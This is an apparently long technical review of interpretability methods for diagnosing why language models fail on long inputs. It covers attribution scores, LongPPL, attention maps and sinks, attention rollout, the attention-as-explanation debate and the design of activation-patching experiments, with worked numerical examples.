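
| Benchmark | Task | Failing model | Average input, tokens | Failures | With a clean token pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | Qwen3-4B | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
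| MATH | Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

On GAIA2, the researchers excluded 68% of the failures because they found no valid contrast token, and another 12% because the model never stopped generating. Step 3 therefore keeps failures that one different token would have prevented and discards those where the model had already gone too far wrong for one token to fix. Even if the scores explained every clean GAIA2 case, they would explain only about one failure in six. The requirement for a valid contrast token may be stricter than necessary. When the researchers tried three other contrast tokens in 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten input tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same.

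The clean GAIA2 cases may not be long-context failures either, because Tan and colleagues compared models of different sizes and did not test Qwen3-4B on the relevant part of each input alone. The other three benchmarks have inputs of at most a few paragraphs, so their results are evidence about the method but not about long inputs.

### What the scores showed

On IFEval, EvalPlus and GAIA2, the input scores alone revealed a pattern in most of the clean cases. The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was that relevant tokens had too little influence. On IFEval, this accounted for 70% of cases, while too much influence from irrelevant tokens accounted for 5% and a combination of both for 25%. Irrelevant tokens mattered more on EvalPlus and GAIA2. In one coding task, for example, a function had to list the even numbers between a and b, regardless of which was larger. Qwen3-0.6B started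 the range at a instead of the smaller of the two. An earlier "(a" in the prompt had a high score in that model and a much lower one in Qwen3-8B.

Mathematical errors were much harder to explain. In one case, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20 and had written 1.4, then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The mistake is probably in the calculation, and scores for the input tokens give little information about that. The input scores did not explain 23 of the 57 clean cases from the three short benchmarks, and a substantial share of the mathematics cases remained unexplained even after a layer-by-layer analysis.

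These categories depend on people reading heatmaps. Before discussing the definitions, two annotators agreed on the type of failure in 39% of IFEval cases, 40% of MATH cases and 58% of EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, they agreed in 83% of EvalPlus cases, but Tan and colleagues didn't repeat the measurement on the other two benchmarks. The paper gives no agreement figures for GAIA2, where a heatmap covers thousands of tokens and is presumably harder to read.

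A more objective test used 60 failures from all four benchmarks. The researchers masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model's first choice was no longer the wrong token. With AttnLRP, this always worked and took 1.7 tokens on average. CP-LRP, its simpler variant, took 2.0 tokens, and the gradient took 3.7 and sometimes failed. Knowing that an error can depend on about two tokens is useful for debugging a prompt. But the test had no control with randomly chosen tokens, so it's unclear how easily masking any token would change these predictions. It also counted any new first choice as a fix, even if that choice was wrong too.

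The masking test also can't confirm the more common diagnosis, that the evidence had too little influence. It removes tokens that favoured the error, so it can only confirm that some tokens had too much. To test whether the evidence had too little, one would have to strengthen it and see whether the answer changes.

Tan and colleagues also ran larger models on the IFEval errors of Qwen3-0.6B. The larger models corrected most of the errors, and the instruction's total score became clearly negative. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models improve for the right reason. However, part of the shift follows from how the scores are calculated. They are portions of Δℓ, so most of them can be expected to become negative when Δℓ does, and the scores for the rest of the prompt also fell.

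### Following an error through the layers

An attribution graph may help when the input scores don't. Its nodes are the vectors at each position and layer, and its links show how much relevance passes between them. One backward pass gives the scores of all the nodes but not of the links. Computing the links between two layers takes a separate backward pass from each position in the upper layer, or n passes for n tokens.

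Tan and colleagues reduce this to n/B passes by copying the lower layer's vectors B times, starting each copy from a different position, and processing all the copies together. For an input of 252 tokens, a batch of 16 cut the time from 1.26 seconds to 0.09. For 1,508 tokens, the longest input they timed, a batch of 8 cut it only from 6.23 seconds to 2.67, and a batch of 16 was slower than a batch of 8. With a batch of 8, an average GAIA2 input would need about 1,550 passes for each pair of layers, though skipping positions with negligible scores reduces the number. The documentation for *Debug-XAI*, Microsoft's code for the study, describes graphs for more than 10,000 tokens as tractable.

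In one case, a graph suggested a cause that the heatmap did not show. The prompt told Qwen3-0.6B to repeat the request and then suggest two names in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First" instead of an opening bracket. In the heatmap, the words about brackets had scores that favored the correct token, but the logit for "First" was still 5.25 higher. In the graph, the bracket was ahead at layer 16, and "First" then gained more support in layers 18, 20 and 23. If that is right, the instruction affected the model's prediction, but later layers outweighed its effect. Confirming this would require intervening on those layers, especially since You et al. showed that AttnLRP's scores can depend on how a program orders its multiplications.

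The heatmaps also leave out attention sinks, one of the suspected causes of long-context failure. Sinks often receive so much relevance that they would swamp the other tokens, so Tan and colleagues exclude the first token and other special tokens when they scale the colours. In the graph for one mathematics error, the first token was a main source of support for the wrong answer, and the preceding reasoning contributed very little.

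### Errors that build up

An agent can misread a date in a tool result, copy it into a plan, and book the wrong day twenty steps later. For GAIA2, the four models had to pick the first token that commits the agent to a failing action and skip earlier speculative text, so here they would pick the booking. As in the example of the pens, direct scores would be high for the plan and almost zero for the tool result. The agent would appear to have underweighted the tool result, although it misread the date thousands of tokens earlier. Walker and Ewetz's attribution graph partly addresses this problem. For errors that accumulate over several steps, Tan and colleagues suggest contrasting whole phrases or steps, but leave this to future work.

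It is also unclear how far the results apply to larger models. The failures came from models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and slightly larger models already corrected most of the IFEval errors. Longer inputs may also make the attribution scores less reliable. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven attribution methods on needle-in-a-haystack tasks, where the responsible text is known, and found problems that they link to growing input length. Their own method adds an adjustable bias to the attention on each input token and optimises it to measure that token's effect on the output. They report that it is 10–30% more accurate than the others and remains effective up to 10,000 tokens, which is still shorter than the average GAIA2 input.

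### Which output tokens depend on distant text?

The methods so far start from one output token and look for its causes in the input. One can also go through a text and ask which of its tokens needed distant information at all. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, compute each token's probability twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last K tokens:

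LSD = log P(token | all preceding text) − log P(token | last K tokens)

LSD stands for long-short difference, and K is usually 4,096. A token counts as dependent on distant text if it meets two conditions. Its LSD must be above 2, which means the full text makes it at least 7.4 times as probable, and its probability with the full text must be at least 0.135. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full text. Suppose a contract sets a notice period of 90 days on page 150 and refers to it again on page 299. If the "90" on page 299 has a probability of 0.8 with the full text and 0.02 with only the last few pages, its LSD is 3.7 and it counts as dependent. The word "days" after it doesn't count, because its probability is nearly the same in both cases. On a retrieval test where the answer tokens are known, the two conditions together separated them from the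 other tokens with 98.2% accuracy.

Fang and colleagues wanted to fix perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text (the exponential of the average negative log-probability, so lower is better). Across a set of long-context models, ordinary perplexity on government reports had almost no correlation (−0.11) with scores on LongBench, a long-context benchmark. LongPPL, perplexity on the selected tokens only, had a correlation of −0.96. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) reports a later example of the problem. A change to the position encoding cut Llama-2-7B's perplexity at 8,192 tokens from over 100 to 4.39 on an arithmetic task, but the lower figure still overstated what the model could do.

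The reason is that few tokens depend strongly on distant text. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) repeated the procedure with a different reference model and selected 3,920 tokens in 49 government reports, or 80 per report. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently, and found that 75–80% of these predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens, even in long documents. Weak dependence is much more common. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), doubling the context usually made more than 40% of tokens at least slightly easier to predict.

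Diagnosing a failure this way requires a second, stronger model. A model that can't use distant text predicts no better with it, so comparing its own probabilities with and without that text misses the tokens where it fails. Fang and colleagues found that LongPPL stopped distinguishing good from bad long-context models when each model selected its own tokens. The stronger model should therefore select the tokens. The failing model's probabilities on those tokens then show where it needed distant information and didn't use it, but not which distant sentence it needed.

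Vakilian and colleagues have a variant that doesn't require the correct token, so it can also run while a model is writing an answer. It compares the model's probability distribution over the next token given the full text with the distribution given only the last 32 tokens. When they measure how much context a prediction needs, they hide the earlier text with an attention mask instead of deleting it. They also used this variant to raise the probability of tokens that depend on distant text, which improved answers on question-answering tasks.

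Since 2024, researchers have used the comparison mostly in training. Fang and colleagues gave tokens that benefit from distant text up to five times the normal weight, and after 100 training steps Llama-2-7B scored 46% on a retrieval test instead of 24%. With other training data, the weighting brought no gain on that test after 100 steps. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) starts from a similar idea. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) selects training documents by their density of tokens that benefit from distant text, and finds that more training does not make up for too low a selection threshold.

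*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used LongPPL to measure progress in 109 training runs. A formula based on model size and the amounts of short and long training text predicted the logarithm of LongPPL for larger models with an average error below 2%. LongPPL is less useful for short inputs. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which studied short reasoning texts, it correlated at about 0.6 with the outcome of interest, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

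### One low score, several possible causes

Even if the scores are accurate and the evidence in the river example had almost no influence on the answer, this doesn't identify the cause. For one attention head at the last position, with the rest of the network held fixed, the evidence's contribution to Δℓ is roughly its attention weight times the effect its value would have at full weight. A contribution of −0.08 could come from a weight of 0.01 and an effect of −8, or from a weight of 0.5 and an effect of −0.16. The head gave little weight to the evidence in the first case, whereas in the second it gave the evidence half its weight, but the value would have had little effect even at full weight. AttnLRP splits relevance equally between weight and value, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases.

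The low weight has several possible causes. The weight is E/(E + C), where E is the exponential of the evidence's score and C is the sum of the exponentials of the scores at all other positions. If E and C are equal, the weight is 0.5. Attention dilution lowers it to 0.01 if added filler makes C 99 times as large. The weight also falls to 0.01 if C stays the same and the evidence's score drops by 4.6. That drop could come from the effect of a greater distance on RoPE, or from an earlier layer's failure to copy "river" to the position of the number. Poor training could produce any of these faults.

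Comparing long and short contexts has the same limitation, but the comparison can serve as the measurement in an experiment that does separate causes. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small hybrid models that alternate ordinary attention layers with more efficient layers, which either read only nearby text or compress the past into a fixed-size summary. LongPPL alone could not show which layers carried the distant information, so they limited one kind of layer at a time to about 2,048 tokens. Limiting the ordinary attention layers raised LongPPL sharply in every hybrid, while limiting the efficient layers hardly changed it, even in designs where those layers could in principle carry information over any distance.

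## What can attention maps show, and what can they hide?

A researcher can't tell from an attribution score alone whether a head barely attended to the evidence or attended to it but passed on nothing useful. Attention weights help because the model computes them at every step and the researcher can inspect them directly.

An attention map is a grid of one head's attention weights on one input. Each cell shows how much the row's position reads from the column's position. Every row sums to 1, and the causal mask makes everything above the diagonal zero. A bright line just below the diagonal means that the head reads the previous token, and a vertical stripe means that many positions read the same token. In the river example, we hope to find a bright cell in the row for the final "is" and the column for 4821.

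A cell in a head's attention map shows what share of the head's attention went from one token to another on this input. Whether that share is large depends on the length of the text. A head that spread its attention evenly over 100,000 tokens would give each of them 0.00001. A weight of 0.01 on the evidence is a thousand times that, even though 99% of the head's attention is elsewhere.

### The first token and the average head

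Attention sinks receive much of the attention in most maps. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that the first token received 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement of 46.7% in a model with 15 billion parameters, and 83% in one of its layers.

Plotting software usually scales its colours to the largest value. Suppose a head gives 0.60 to the first token, 0.02 to the evidence and 0.0001 to a typical filler token. The evidence is drawn at a thirtieth of full intensity and looks almost as blank as the filler, although its weight is 200 times as large. Leaving out the first column or using a logarithmic scale makes the difference visible.

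It's worth keeping the first token's weight as a separate number, though, because it helps to interpret a fall in the weight on the evidence. The ratio between two weights in a row depends only on the scores of those two positions. If added filler takes weight away and changes nothing else, the evidence and the first token lose weight in the same proportion. If the evidence's own score has dropped, it loses weight relative to the first token. (In practice, extra text can also change the queries and keys, so this is a clue and not a proof.)

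*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that models need attention sinks to learn to use long contexts well, so a large sink is not a fault in itself.

Averaging attention over heads can also hide a head that retrieves the evidence. If one head in a 1,024-head model puts 0.9 of its attention on the evidence and each of the others puts 0.0001 there, the average is about 0.001. The average would be the same if every head put 0.001 on the evidence and none retrieved it. It is therefore better to look at heads separately, or to learn which ones to trust, as AT2 does.

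### Large weights that write almost nothing

A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so the weight is only half of what determines its output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure the length of the product instead:

‖αⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V) W_O

Here αⱼ is the attention weight on position j, and f(xⱼ) is the vector that the head would write if it gave that position all of its attention. With invented vector lengths, the earlier example could look like this:

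| Position | Attention weight | Length of f(x) | Length of what the head writes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First token | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Evidence | 0.02 | 5 | 0.10 |

The evidence has a thirtieth of the first token's weight but contributes more than three times as much to the output.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, which reads text in both directions. Its heads put much of their weight on a separator token, which marks the break between paragraphs and has no meaning of its own. The larger the weight on this token, the shorter its vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), so it added little to the heads' output. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. First tokens in more recent models seem to work similarly, since *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that their value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens.

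A cell that looks weak in an attention map may also be the one that matters. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which contributes twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

Value-weighted norms are an improvement that takes little extra compute, but they measure only the size of a head's output. A long vector can point in a direction that doesn't affect the choice between 4821 and 7130, and two long vectors can cancel out. Some methods for finding retrieval heads therefore score a head's output by its effect on the answer.

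### Positions that hold information from elsewhere

Each column of an attention map is labeled with an input token, but after the first layer the vector at that position also contains whatever earlier heads have copied there.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper about Anthropic's tool for studying attention heads, describes a case in Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. The head was responding to information about Zambia stored at that position, not to the word "a" itself. An earlier head had written that information there after reading "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. The later head tends to attend from a place to something that doesn't belong with it. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to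 0.08.

The same thing could easily happen with evidence in a long document. Suppose the document contains the sentence "The secret code of the river is 4821." One head might gather the sentence's content at the full stop, and a later head, at the end of the input, might attend to that full stop. The later head's map would then show a weight near zero on the number, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had missed it.

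Attention rollout tries to correct for this by following the weights back through the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, define it as follows:

1. Average the attention weights over all heads in a layer to get a matrix W.
2. Allow for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward, by taking A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix.
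3. Multiply the matrices of all the layers: rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁.

Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, the full stop gives 0.6 of its attention to the number 4821, and the final token gives 4821 none. In the second, the final token gives 0.8 of its attention to the full stop and again none to 4821. With each layer's attention multiplied by 0.5, the path from the final token through the full stop to 4821 has a weight of (0.5 × 0.8) × (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.12. The second layer's map alone shows a weight of 0 from the final token to 4821.

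Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They compared the weights with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlation for the raw weights was 0.69 in the first layer and between −0.11 and 0.29 in the others. For rollout, it rose to 0.71 in the last layer. On a larger model that judges the sentiment of film reviews, they compared the weights with gradients, and the correlation was below 0.15 for every version of the weights.

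Rollout is a poor choice for today's language models. Abnar and Zuidema, whose models had no causal mask, warn that such a mask will bias the results towards early tokens. The attention sink makes this bias extreme. The first token can attend only to itself, so in rollout any share that reaches it stays there. Rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal weight, so if every position gives half of its attention to the first token, a quarter of the remaining share moves there at each layer. After 32 layers, 0.75³², or about 0.01%, is left for the rest of the text.

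*AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to models that generate text and compared it with the paper's own method, also called AtMan, which changes attention and measures the effect on the output. On a question-answering dataset, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan. Rollout also gives the same explanation whichever output one wants to explain. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout, but treats the result only as a description of how attention passes between layers, not of what happens to the model's vectors.

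### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers used attention weights as explanations before transformers became common. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* on recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. The networks they tested combined the results with one attention layer. One network judged a film review to be negative and gave a high attention weight to "waste". Jain and Wallace moved the attention to other words, mainly "was", and kept the rest of the network fixed. The output stayed at 0.01, where 0 is fully negative. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be the word responsible, so highlighting either one is misleading.

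They also compared the weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores. The average rank correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets, and the correlations with leave-one-out scores were similar. In a simpler model, where each vector contained only its own word, the correlation with gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. This difference fits the problem of positions that hold information from elsewhere, because a recurrent network also mixes each word with its neighbours before the attention layer.

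Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained part of the network computes the weights, but Jain and Wallace had overwritten them separately for each text. An average review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is not surprising that other combinations of weights give the same output. The existence of these combinations doesn't show that a real model would use them.

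Some of the tasks also turned out not to need attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced a network to weight all words equally, its score on sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so rearranging the weights could hardly have changed much on that task. The score for recognising diabetes in hospital notes fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then trained complete models to make the same predictions as the originals with different attention weights. This worked, although the alternative weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the alternative weights were as informative, they used each set of weights in a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, the network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the original weights had captured something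 about which words matter. On one of the four datasets, however, the alternative weights did just as well as the original ones.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the usefulness of attention as an explanation depends on whether the explanation must be plausible, meaning it makes sense to a person, or faithful, meaning it describes what the model did. Finding the cause of an error requires a faithful explanation.

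Later work has not settled the debate, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. But choosing a method in practice has become easier. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone should use attention to rank input tokens by importance when other methods exist for that purpose. Kadem and Zheng (2026) write in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that interventions on heads have become a key way to establish causes.

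Attention and causal effect can also differ in transformers. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied a model trained on a problem in number theory, whose input is a list of numbered coefficients. In activation patching, the 31st coefficient had the largest effect on the output, but it received less than 0.01 of the attention in the head that the paper examined. The 11th was one of the two positions that received the most attention overall, but it was not among the ten with the largest effect.

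In long-context failures, attention maps accurately show where heads attend. The attention weight on the evidence can also predict errors, as Liu found, but the maps can't show that this weight caused the errors.

### Fitting the maps into memory

A full map has one entry for every pair of positions. At 131,072 tokens, that is about 17 billion entries, and each normally takes two bytes. The table gives the totals for a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer.

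| What to store | Memory |
| --- | --- |
| Full map, one head | 34 GB |
| Full maps, all 1,024 heads | 35 TB |
| Averages over blocks of 32 by 32 tokens, all heads | 34 GB |
| One row, all heads | 270 MB |

Storing only the half below the diagonal would halve all of these except the last. Normal use doesn't require this memory, because programs such as FlashAttention compute the map in small blocks and never hold all of it at once. A researcher who wants the weights has to recompute them.

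The simplest solution is to compute a single row of the attention map. This requires only the query at one position and the keys at earlier positions, which the model usually keeps in memory. The obvious choice is the row where the model produced its first wrong token, since most of the other rows show how it processed filler.

One row can miss an important step, though. If the early head in the river example fails to copy "river" to the position of 4821, the last row shows only that the later head did not find the number. One also needs the row at 4821 to see whether the early head read "river". Keeping extra rows is practical, since even a hundred take only 27 GB.

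Block averages give an overview of the whole text but can hide a single strong link. If the attention weight from one token to another is 0.9 and the rest of the block is near zero, the average over 1,024 cells is about 0.0009. Keeping the largest value in each block avoids this.

Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, search for the important blocks without computing the full map:

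1. Divide the text into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens.
2. For each block that reads, divide the earlier text into k stretches and cut each stretch in half.
3. Score every half by comparing the reading block with one block from that half. Keep the k halves with the highest scores.
4. Cut those in half again and repeat until each is a single block.
5. Run the model with only the remaining links, and look for the smallest k at which it still produces the same next two tokens.

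Memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. On needle tests with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, the researchers removed 90–96% of the links and could still see the path to the needle. In one 1,000-token test, they compared the links that remained when the model found the needle (k = 6) with those that remained when it failed (k = 3). The needle's information seemed to travel partly through blocks in between, as the full-stop example would suggest.

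Rosser and colleagues intend the method for 100,000 tokens and more, but the longest needle test they show has 20,000. Step 3 uses a single block to decide whether to keep a long stretch, so it could discard a stretch whose only relevant block is elsewhere in it. A fixed k also removes a larger share of the links late in the text, where there are more blocks to choose from, and retrieval of needles near the end began to fail above 8,000 tokens. Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for the results, and the method leaves out the feed-forward parts of the model.

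The method might also remove the failure it is being used to explain. It removes links before the softmax, so the remaining weights again sum to 1. If the model failed because filler had taken weight from the evidence, removing the filler would restore that weight and might correct the answer. Requiring the same two output tokens would reveal this, but it could also force k up until the map is no longer sparse.

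### Retraining a model to attend to less

One can also train the model to have a simpler attention map, instead of simplifying the map afterwards. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add a gate to every link between two positions. Each gate is either open or closed, and the query and key determine how likely it is to open. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction error close to its original level.

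After this training, GPT-2 needed only 0.22% of its links and OLMo-7B needed 0.44%. In GPT-2 this is far less than one link per head and position, so most heads attend to nothing most of the time, which normal softmax attention doesn't allow. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, nine heads accounted for 90% of the retrained GPT-2's preference for the correct answer, compared with 61 in the original.

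Draye and colleagues trained on sequences of only 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo-7B, so we don't yet know whether their method works on long inputs. Retraining also changes the model. If the original fails at 100,000 tokens, the retrained version may succeed, or fail for another reason, so a clear attention map of the retrained model is weak evidence about why the original failed.

### What a head does on other inputs

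A head that attends to the needle in one attention map may behave differently on other text, so the label "needle-finding head" needs checking. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to check such labels by showing when a head is active across a broad sample of text. They report that a head's behaviour across that sample rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

Researchers first noticed one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 because it helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also connects the parts of long words split into several tokens, and the two parts of years, such as "1" and "776". Only a systematic test revealed that the head responds strongly to years from 1000 to 1986 but not to later ones.

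Earlier work had identified another head by its role in choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question. It seems to have the broader role of finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is a single function, but they aren't fully convinced.

This matters for long-context research because needle tests are also a narrow task. A head that finds needles may do something else when the model reads a contract, and damaging it may affect more than retrieval. Luger and colleagues note that heads that often attend over long distances are less studied, and they want to see HeadVis used on long contexts. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a version that researchers can now use on open models, covering more than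 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### Why a head read where it did

An attention map doesn't explain why a head gives one part of the context more weight than another. If a head gives more weight to 7130 than to 4821, it takes further tests to find what about the superseded note caused this.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, answer such questions by splitting up the score. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector from the residual stream as a sum of a few features. A feature is a direction in the stream that tends to have a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Because the score is a product of the vectors at the two positions, it becomes a sum over pairs of features:

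s = Σ_a Σ_b q_a k_b (u_aᵀ W_QK u_b) + remainder

Here q_a is the strength of feature a at the position that attends, k_b is the strength of feature b at the position it attends to, u_a and u_b are the directions of the two features, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. The remainder contains constant terms and anything the features don't capture.

In the river example, suppose a match on "code of the river" adds 6 to the scores of both numbers, and a feature for revised figures adds 1 more to the score of 7130. The head then gives 7130 about 2.7 times as much weight as 4821, and the list of pairs shows that the difference comes from the feature for revised figures.

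Kamath and colleagues tested some of their explanations by intervention. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short text that mentions visits to Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". In the heads that carry the name, an important pair links the second "Aunt" to a feature for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally". When they removed this feature from the keys of those heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. In a multiple-choice question, they changed the model's answer by moving a "correct answer" feature from one option to another.

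Other researchers study the same question with different tools. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts.

Feature pairs don't fully account for position or competition between tokens, two of the main suspected causes of failure on long inputs. In models with RoPE, the attention score also depends on position, which the features in the residual stream don't fully capture. Kamath and colleagues expect that the method can be extended to these models. The pairs also explain a score only before the softmax, and the evidence can keep the same score while filler takes most of its attention weight. Kamath and colleagues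 can compute the pairs for every competing position too, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter, and at 100,000 tokens there are too many to inspect by hand.

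## How is an intervention on a model's internals designed?

A head's attention to the evidence may drop every time a model gets the river's code wrong, even if the drop doesn't cause the error. To test whether it does, a researcher changes something inside the model during a run, lets the rest of the computation continue, and checks whether the answer changes. The result depends on what they change, what they put in its place and how they measure the effect, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same head.

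### What to change

| What changes | In the river example | What an effect would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An input token | Replace 4821 in the text with another number | The answer depends on that token |
| A link between two positions | Stop the final "is" from reading the number | The answer depends on what passes directly between them |
| A head's output | Remove what one head writes at the final "is" | The answer depends on that head |
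| The residual stream at one layer and position | Replace the whole vector at the final "is" after layer 20 | The vector carries something the answer depends on |
| A path between two components | Change what an early head passes to one later head, and nothing else | The later head uses the early head's output |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises starting with the residual stream before moving on to heads and paths. Because the stream is a running sum of component outputs, relatively few tests are enough to find the layers and positions that matter, but those tests can't show which component wrote the relevant part.

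### What to put in its place

The simplest replacement is zero, but zero has no special meaning inside a model. Suppose one number in a head's output is 5 on ordinary text and 7 when the head has found the river's code. Training has adjusted the later layers to a value of about 5. Zero ablation removes 7, but only 2 of that is related to the code. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output, here about 5, so it removes about 2.

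This is one case of a general objection, that an intervention can push a model into internal states that never occurred in training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes one way this distorts results. Before a model computes its logits, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's magnitude. Removing a head's output usually reduces that magnitude, so the division makes everything else larger, including other components' support for the right answer. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, zeroing one head in the last attention layer could raise the logit of the correct token even when the head had been supporting that token.

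Mean ablation isn't always the better choice. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. The paper uses zero ablation and treats it only as a test of how sensitive the model is to losing a head.

The replacement value can also come from running the model on another real input. Each part of the model then has a value it could produce in normal use, although the combination of values may never occur.

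### Copying values from another run

Replacing an internal value with one from another run is called activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean input, which it answers correctly, and save its internal values.
2. Run it on a corrupted input, which is similar but has a different answer.
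3. Run it on the corrupted input again, and overwrite one internal value with the saved one.

The effect is the share of the lost preference that comes back:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. Suppose the clean text gives the river's code as 4821 and the corrupted text gives it as 9350. The logit for 4821 minus the logit for 9350 is 8 in the clean run and −8 in the corrupted run. Copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run changes the difference from −8 to −2, so the recovery is 6/16, or 0.375.

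Denoising copies a value from the clean run into the corrupted one to test whether that value is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies a value from the corrupted run into the clean one to test whether the value it replaces is necessary to keep the answer. Denoising is usually more informative for failures on long inputs, because a change that repairs the failing run is more direct evidence about the failure. Noising shows what success depends on, which may be unrelated to what went wrong in a particular failure.

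The choice of measure also matters. Accuracy would miss the head in this example, because the model still answers 9350 when the difference is −2. Probabilities are hard to compare between runs because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probability also can't fall below zero, so if the corrupted run already gives 4821 a probability near zero, this measure won't reveal a head that suppresses 4821.

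Both papers favor the logit difference, but it can mislead too. A patch that wrecks the model's predictions may make the two logits about equal. The difference is then about 0, and the formula gives a recovery of about 0.5 even though the model no longer predicts either number. Looking at the two logits separately reveals this.

Some older studies corrupt the input by adding random noise to the vectors of the important words. Zhang and Nanda tested this on a task in which GPT-2 small reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had identified the attention heads involved, including "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the end. On normal sentences, these heads give "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. If the corrupted sentence instead makes Mary the giver, they do the same for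 "John". With noise, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads that guides the name movers brought back the model's full preference for "Mary" after a swap of names (1.04), but only half of it after noise (0.49). The noise apparently damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information.

### Building a pair of long inputs

A good long-context pair changes only the value in the evidence. For example, one text of 100,000 tokens might have "The secret code of the river is 4821" in the middle, and its copy would have 9350 there instead. The two numbers must have the same number of tokens, so that position 70,000 holds the same token in both texts and every saved vector has an exact counterpart. They should also differ in their first token, because the logit difference compares only candidates for the next token.

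This pair shows which components carry the number, but almost nothing about how the model finds it. In both runs the relevant head attends to the river's code in the same place, so its attention weights hardly differ and copying them changes nothing. To study how the model finds the number, one can add a second sentence, "The secret code of the canal is 9350", and swap "river" and "canal" in the corrupted copy, provided that these words also have equal token counts. The correct answer is then in a different place, and patching can reveal the earlier components that direct the head's attention to it.

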